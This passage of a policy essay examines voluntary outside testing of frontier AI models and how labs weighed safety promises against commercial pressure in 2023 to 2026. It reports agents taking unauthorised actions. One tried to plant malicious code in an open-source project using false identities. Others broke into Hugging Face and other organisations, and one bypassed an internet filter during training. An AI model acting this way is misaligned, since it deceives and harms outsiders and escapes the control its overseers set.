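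Companies launched other models without first giving UK AISI access. Google told Time magazine in August 2025 that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to UK AISI only after releasing it to the public in March. This was the model whose late safety report had led British parliamentarians to accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In 2026 Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations but not to UK AISI.

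Outside testing has made some products safer at release than they would otherwise have been, which so far supports the view that working with labs can reform them. But the record also supports the view that labs absorb outside scrutiny while keeping control, because testing has not given outsiders authority over whether or when a company releases a model, and it has not kept companies from skipping a test.

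### The White House and its own testers

President Trump's administration kept the American institute but changed its emphasis, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he presented this as a break with regulation in the name of national security, although the centre's work stayed largely the same. It still tested models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan.

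On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of participating companies to five, the highest yet for voluntary testing in the United States. Meta was not among them. NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned after a few months.

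The administration had also started to worry about the newest models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks. It considered requiring a government review before release. Trump withdrew an early version of an executive order because of concerns that it might make American AI less competitive, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 2 June he signed a version that made review voluntary.

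The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, would work as follows:

- Security agencies and the Treasury design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
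- Developers and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and a lab could offer two days or none without breaking any rule. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The tests under the order cover only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI had also tested whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. The order does not name CAISI, and gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST.

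In the following days, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

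The administration finished its framework by early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can hardly judge whether a lab follows it.

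CAISI's reports remained halted after the end of the work that had supposedly required the halt. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publication. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was running both organisations.

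CAISSI's independence had also shrunk. In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult, and a Commerce official claimed that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political staff would alter or bury findings the industry disliked. Others hoped being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money.

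CAISI, the US government's testing body, needs more money. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on UK AISI, even though most frontier labs are based in the US. A small centre can still run good tests when labs cooperate, as the discovery of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent showed, but it has little capacity to examine several new models at once or to build its own tests for risks the companies have overlooked.

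In the autumn the administration became somewhat more willing to make demands. Its new AI task force declared on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But incident reports describe what a model has already done, so they are no substitute for finding problems before release.

### Britain's access and its debate over a law

UK AISI has more money than its American counterpart and continued to publish, but it depends on American companies for access to their models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official defended it,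 saying that the companies were American and the administration wanted to protect US systems first.

According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic apparently complied by withholding Mythos 5.1. The company said this was because only a set of American organisations had the model. Earlier in the year the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company may have had little choice. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, instead writes that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model. The public evidence doesn't settle how much of this was Anthropic's own decision.

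Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American official had called the request standard policy for every new frontier model. Both statements can be true if American testers had finished with Astra first, but then the British institute would have to wait for them to finish with each new frontier model.

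The administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report recounted in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that ministers had spent weeks working with the US government and the labs to retain this access. They had raised it at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, and the need for so much diplomacy shows that the access is not secure.

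The institute's findings in the meantime showed why such access matters. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports on 122 cyber test runs that UK AISI carried out between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of them, about 8 per cent, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

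In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters to find out the most the models could do, so we can't infer from the results how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. The 17 to 2 split is also weak evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than the other model, since it depends on how many runs each model had, and one run can contain several unauthorised actions. But the episode does show that a model pursuing a task can deceive strangers without anyone asking it to.

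It also shows that outside testing has dangers of its own. The maintainer whom the agent approached had not agreed to take part in an experiment. In a separate case, Meta disclosed in August that a misconfigured test by Irregular, a security firm, had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. More testing by more organisations would increase this risk unless they isolate the models better.

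British politicians have discussed a legal duty for years. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and that November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding. No such law has followed. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but defended the voluntary system on the grounds that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American request in September showed the weakness of that defence.

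In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, who pointed out that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The government was considering amending a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents, but the changes might apply only to operators of essential services that AI systems attack.

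A testing law would be difficult to write. Parliament would have to decide what happens after a bad result, and whether the law covers only the underlying model or also the agents that companies build from it, with their tools, passwords and permissions. A duty to submit models would give testers access but no veto, so a company could comply and then release a model against their advice. A British law also can't easily force an American company to hand over a model that the US government has told it to keep in the country. The company could choose not to sell the model in Britain.

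For now the government has chosen to spend more on the institute. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget plans included an additional £120 million. The money will pay for more staff and better tests, but *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. It needs the goodwill of the companies it works with, and relying on it to enforce a law might put that goodwill at risk.

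### Evaluators inside the labs

Some labs have offered private groups closer access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who would have nearly the same access inside the lab as an employee. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These examiners could see models the company uses internally but hasn't released, and watch how managers respond to a bad result. Pre-deployment testers usually see one model shortly before launch, so embedded evaluators would be a considerable improvement if the arrangement works as described.

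The pledges have the same legal weakness as the older arrangements. The Associated Press pointed out in November that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and forgo their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked what role remained for government testing if the largest companies were also being encouraged to hire their own examiners. His question applies equally to the external auditors that signatories of the September Accord have agreed to hire.

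Whether embedded evaluators have any independence will become clearer when one wants to publish something its host would prefer to keep private. Until then, the pledges resemble the Bletchley agreement in its first months, in that a company has promised access on terms it can change. Both reformers and abolitionists would have expected a company to promise that much.

State governments may also provide outside testing. New York plans a centre to test frontier systems independently, conduct research and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). The centre would be outside White House control, but it would still need the companies to give it their models.

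### Who weakened the arrangement

In 2024 the labs themselves were the main obstacle to outside testing. They had agreed to it but were slow to allow it, partly because they feared that other countries would ask for the same. Google's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before UK AISI had seen it is another example of a lab hindering testing. The absorption theory predicted such behaviour, since waiting for testers delays a product.

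Most of the damage to outside testing in 2026 came from the US government. White House officials removed CAISI's director, stopped its reports and asked labs to keep new models from Britain. OpenAI talked with officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This suggests that labs don't accept outside checks only for show, since OpenAI could conveniently have stayed silent while the government was dismantling one.

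OpenAI did have its own reasons to defend CAISI. Its staff knew the centre, and security agencies might have been more willing to delay a model they thought risky. In March 2025 OpenAI had also proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. A friendly tester with no power to block a release could be useful to a company that wanted to avoid stricter rules.

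The lobbying is therefore only modest evidence against absorption. Suppose, using invented figures, that it had a 70 per cent chance of happening if reform works and a 50 per cent chance if labs absorb reforms. Someone who started with even odds would then lower the probability of absorption from 50 to about 42 per cent. The direction of that change matters more than the figures, and it is the opposite of what a simple story about companies destroying their own oversight would suggest.

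Commercial pressure still had some influence, much of it through politics. Trump withdrew the stricter order because of worries about American competitiveness. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. This is close to the racing model with countries in place of companies, since a government that fears losing to China will be reluctant to slow its own labs. Cairncross's motives seem to have been different, as he wanted security officials to have more say over powerful models. That can mean more scrutiny of the labs, but also more secrecy towards the public.

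Abolitionists can reply that it makes little difference who obstructed outside testing. If access is voluntary, a lab can refuse it, a president can forbid a lab to share a model with an ally, and officials can silence their own testers. All three happened within three years of the Bletchley summit. People who spent those years building relationships between labs and governments can't be sure that any of them will survive the next election or quarrel over a defence contract.

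This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary testing, and many reformers accept it and want to put testing into law. Some members of Congress have drafted bills to give the American centre permanent legal standing, but Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that none had passed. A statute would make it harder for an official to close the centre, though a hostile administration could still cut its funding or appoint a compliant director.

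A ban would face a similar problem. MIRI's treaty would require governments to monitor chips and training runs for years, far more intrusively than CAISI or UK AISI monitors anything now. The United States would have to be one of the first two signatories. Since June 2026, its government has kept testers with $10 million in funding from publishing their assessments, which makes it harder to trust with either a testing law or a halt.

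## Decisions in which safety promises met commercial pressure

Labs find most safety promises easy to keep until keeping one would delay a product or let a rival catch up. Journalists and the labs have described a dozen decisions made under this pressure in enough detail to compare them. They range from OpenAI's treatment of a safety team in 2023 to Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026. These decisions are the main evidence on the first check, whether labs keep promises that go against their commercial interests when those promises apply.

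### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. But OpenAI also needed those chips to train new models and to serve a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users. The promise could mean either a fifth of the chips in every year or a fifth spread over four years, which comes to about 5 per cent a year of a total that OpenAI would soon outgrow.

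Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to the promised amount. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI broke the team up. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was no proven playbook for reaching human-level AI and that they took their role very seriously. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* called the reply long-winded and vague. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke its promise because keeping it was expensive.

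The attempt to remove Altman is harder to classify. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had come with a seat on this board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

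A law firm's review of the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman blamed a breakdown in trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the directors had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Critics of engagement often describe the episode as a safety board losing to commerce. Whatever their reasons, the directors had a clear legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision once the staff and the main investor opposed it. Safety advocates who had counted on that power to stop a dangerous project had greatly overestimated it.

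In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, the day before a large Google event. OpenAI had promised to test its models for catastrophic risks before release. The Washington Post reported that staff had about a week to do the tests and that the company planned the launch party before they had finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The tests put GPT-4o within the limits for release, so waiting longer would probably have made no difference in this case. By a yes-or-no measure, OpenAI kept its promise. But its managers fixed the release date before they knew the test results, which they should not have done if the results were supposed to decide the date.

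### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced its first demanding threshold a year later, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. It therefore switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that check questions and answers for weapons advice and controls that make it harder to steal the model's weights.

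The filters add to the cost of running a model. In research on an earlier version, Anthropic measured an increase of about 24 per cent in the computation needed. Nobody had used Claude to make a weapon, and no government required the filters, so the written policy is the best explanation for why Anthropic kept this part of its promise despite the expense. However, the launch went ahead eight days after Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which would probably have taken longer to meet in its original form.

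### Mythos and Fable

By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Version 3.0 of its policy, then six weeks old, did not require this, because the delays it promises apply to models that could automate AI research, not to models that are good at hacking.

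Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's later claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software engineer, reports Amodei's October estimate that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Amodei was defending his company at the time, and no outsider has made a comparable estimate. Still, Anthropic waited when a lab with the strongest model on the market would usually want to sell it. The restriction was less secure than it sounded, since an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

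In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, then had to suspend it under pressure from the US government, which was worried about a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic examined the technique and said it revealed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities", The Next Web reports. By 15 June the company had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate with the Commerce Department.

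Anthropic disputed the reason for the suspension, so it shouldn't count as voluntary restraint. It shows how quickly a government can take a frontier model off the market. Trump had signed an order about two weeks earlier that kept pre-release review voluntary, but officials still got the model suspended. Amodei could hardly object to government intervention in principle. In his essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that governments should have authority to intervene when a model poses significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

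### The pauses after the break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in mid-July. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reports. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success, and agents acquire much of their persistence. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

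OpenAI had not promised to pause after a breach. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, the company still stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and redirected the engineers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, adds that OpenAI was slowing both the development and release of new models.

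On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 of its test runs had found that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. The company then paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers security tasks and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

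That last condition is a small, sensible if-then commitment, but Anthropic wrote it after the event and decided for itself when a team had met it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

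### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In the same weeks, OpenAI faced a test of its written promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which none of its models had reached before. Two days later it began releasing the model, at first to a limited set of organisations.

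OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The company can fairly say that it stopped some work, strengthened its controls and then continued, as the framework allows. But the release came only 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI alone judged that the new safeguards were good enough. The August pause also overlapped with this one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the restraint was due to the framework rather than the break-in.

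In a further incident on 20 September, an agent in training bypassed the filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and everyday use in which its most capable models worked with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to attempts by OpenAI's agents to probe US government websites over the summer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman write that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

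It is unclear when this pause ended. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. By early December its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published measurements for a model called GPT-6.2 and for a later, unreleased model. That suggests work on new models was well under way, but OpenAI may have done some of the training before September, so the measurements don't show when it restarted.

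On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

This is the strongest case for the reformers in 2026. The lab's own researchers found the problem before release, and managers gave up a flagship launch as a result. The abolitionists can point out that the warning came after two months of public embarrassment over agents taking unauthorised actions. Judging by the GPT-4o launch, a similar warning in the spring of 2024 might have been received differently.

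### Six weeks at Anthropic

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November moved the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has built isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is reassuring but also a little alarming, because the company had been training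 frontier models on those systems.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, the delay uses up almost half of that lead, compared with 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese labs. The true loss is smaller, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the time. Amodei acknowledges this in a note, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out.

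The timing of the delay raised suspicion because Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, in an offering that raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But some funds had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes at the close of the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

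Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The company warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. It also means that investors were told about the delay before they bought shares. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins, as Tech Trenches complains.

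### The "pace the frontier" essays and OpenAI's reply

The announcement was part of a wider argument that Amodei had begun in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had started to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal with what he saw as fanatical devotion. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

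He still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, he argued, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during a pause. He believed that they now had something to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of that time.

The essay proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreement with China. By "pacing", it did not mean halting training or technical progress. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support, but that Trump rejected the idea and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Musk's support was qualified. He doubted that research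 itself would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would let a licensed tester or government agency block dangerous models, and would make labs wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. If a lab finished a new model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would prevent each model from helping to build its immediate successor. It could only help with the one after that, so people would have time to study it first.

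Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Anthropic's lobbyists had been less demanding than Amodei. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been pitching to Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change the part about state law. Amodei's essay, published six weeks later, says states should be free to go further than federal law. Reformers can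 take this as progress, but it came after public criticism of a draft that Anthropic had not meant to make public.

thezvi would like Amodei to separate his two objections to a halt, that it is infeasible and that it is undesirable. If he thinks a pause would be good provided that every country joined, his quarrel with abolitionists is about diplomacy. If he thinks it would be bad even then, he owes them a much better argument that AI can be built safely.

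OpenAI replied the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would rise as safety methods improve. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to show that it can handle the risks of the current one, beginning with whether people can monitor what the model is doing. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They did not specify a threshold, a date or who would enforce the limits. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders had already suggested that labs might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities.

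OpenAI did offer a way to measure progress, called perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4 (the square root of 2 × 8), as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures although they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for this but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. A cap on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, because that progress came from later stages of training. Publishing such figures also calls for caution because, under the racing model, labs that know how close their rivals are may cut more corners.

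### What set off the pauses of 2026

| Decision | Length | Cost, as far as anyone has stated it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | February to June | A large part of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate | The model's skill at hacking |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | From June, end unclear | No figure | US government, citing a jailbreak |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Two weeks, largest run held until 28 August | A quarter of production engineering projects stopped during a security sprint | Hugging Face break-in |
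| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | About 150 product engineers reassigned, new features stopped | Claude's break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from warning to release, cyber limits continue | No figure | Critical threshold in its framework |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools on its top models | From late September, end unclear | "Real", according to OpenAI, but no figure | An agent's escape past an internet filter |
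| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release did not happen | One flagship launch | Internal tests and researchers' concerns |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Almost half of a three-month lead | Its own decision to raise security standards |

A written threshold clearly played a part in only one of these eight decisions, the limits on Astra. Three of the decisions followed incidents in which agents had escaped their developers' control. This falls short of what METR and Karnofsky hoped for in 2023, that tests would trigger safeguards before a model did any harm. Christiano's forecast that alarming signs would prompt developers to respond before a catastrophe held up better, at least in July and August.

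The eight decisions in the table also count as far fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence, because perhaps half of them would not have happened without the Hugging Face attack. The attack led directly to OpenAI's August pause, prompted Anthropic to review its records, and was one of the two reasons for Amodei's September essay.

The commercial costs of these promises are real but hard to add up. The pauses themselves were one cost, and Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges also worried some of the labs' startup customers. Still, both companies kept launching products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, just as OpenAI was stopping work on its best models, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing.

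### Whether rivals used the gap

Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Critics of Amodei's plan took this as a sign that when one lab holds back, another can take advantage.

The dates do not support the strongest version of that claim, that Google sped up in response to the delay. Google released Neon twelve days before Amodei's announcement, and a frontier model takes months to develop, so Google must have started it well before the prospectus first mentioned a delay. Google did not need to speed up, because continuing its work was enough to gain ground on two competitors that had stopped some of theirs. Hassabis had backed the call for pacing in September, but his support did not extend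 to delaying these launches.

The racing model would have predicted much of this. In that model, the larger a leader's lead, the more it can do for safety without losing its place, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that Alberto doubted anyone else would catch them. If the model is right, OpenAI and Anthropic will find the next pause harder with Google closer behind. A pause by a third lab that was not in the lead and had not had an incident of its own would be good evidence against the model.

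### How reformers and abolitionists read the pauses

Reformers can argue that labs must prepare before they can show restraint. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 because it employed people who tested whether models stay within their limits, and because its managers had learned to listen to them. Anthropic could move 150 engineers to security because somebody had already worked out what needed fixing. Amodei adds that good practice can spread through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the measure. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that candidates may name the measure partly because they know Anthropic wants to hear it.

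Abolitionists answer that the labs chose when each pause began and ended, and that the most serious pauses came after their agents had attacked other people's computers. Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, welcomes Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race as it prepared to sell shares, and he doesn't want the winner to set the pace. In June, Anthropic had said it would pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* treats this as a pledge the company would never have to honour.

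Another objection would apply even if every pause had been longer. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but argues that a worried company that builds AI anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quoted him before any of the 2026 pauses, but those pauses would be unlikely to change his mind.

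OpenAI and Anthropic gave up launches, engineers' time and part of a lead, which rules out the crude form of absorption, in which a lab never gives up anything that matters to it. They had mostly not promised to do so, and some promises they did make, such as OpenAI's promise of chips for superalignment and Anthropic's general pledge to pause, did not last. The record offers some comfort to people who want labs to be careful, but not to those who want to know in advance that a lab will stop.

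Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks good if AI safety mainly requires competent operations and people who care. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever lab is in the lead.

### Decisions that never become public

Somebody had a reason to talk about each of the twelve cases. A lab may never mention a risky project it has dropped, since that would tell competitors what it had been working on, and it has even less reason to announce a broken promise. Google's models broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked.

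The same conduct could look very different to the public depending on which decisions come to light. Suppose a lab faces 20 hard decisions and keeps its promises in 10 of them. If it publicises six of the kept promises and reporters uncover two of the broken ones, the lab will appear to keep its promises 75 per cent of the time. If two kept promises and six broken ones come out instead, the figure will be 25 per cent.

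OpenAI looks much more careful in 2026 than in 2024, and it may well be, but part of the difference could come from who reported the events. The public heard about the superalignment team's chips and the hurried tests of GPT-4o from unhappy staff and the reporters they spoke to, but heard about most of the 2026 pauses from the companies.

Amodei acknowledges the problem in his first essay. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has so far given evaluators the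 full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect.

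## What insiders and former employees report

Employees see decisions that their companies never announce, so their testimony can fill some gaps in official accounts. But it may be incomplete or biased, because each witness saw only part of a lab and most had money or a reputation at stake.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

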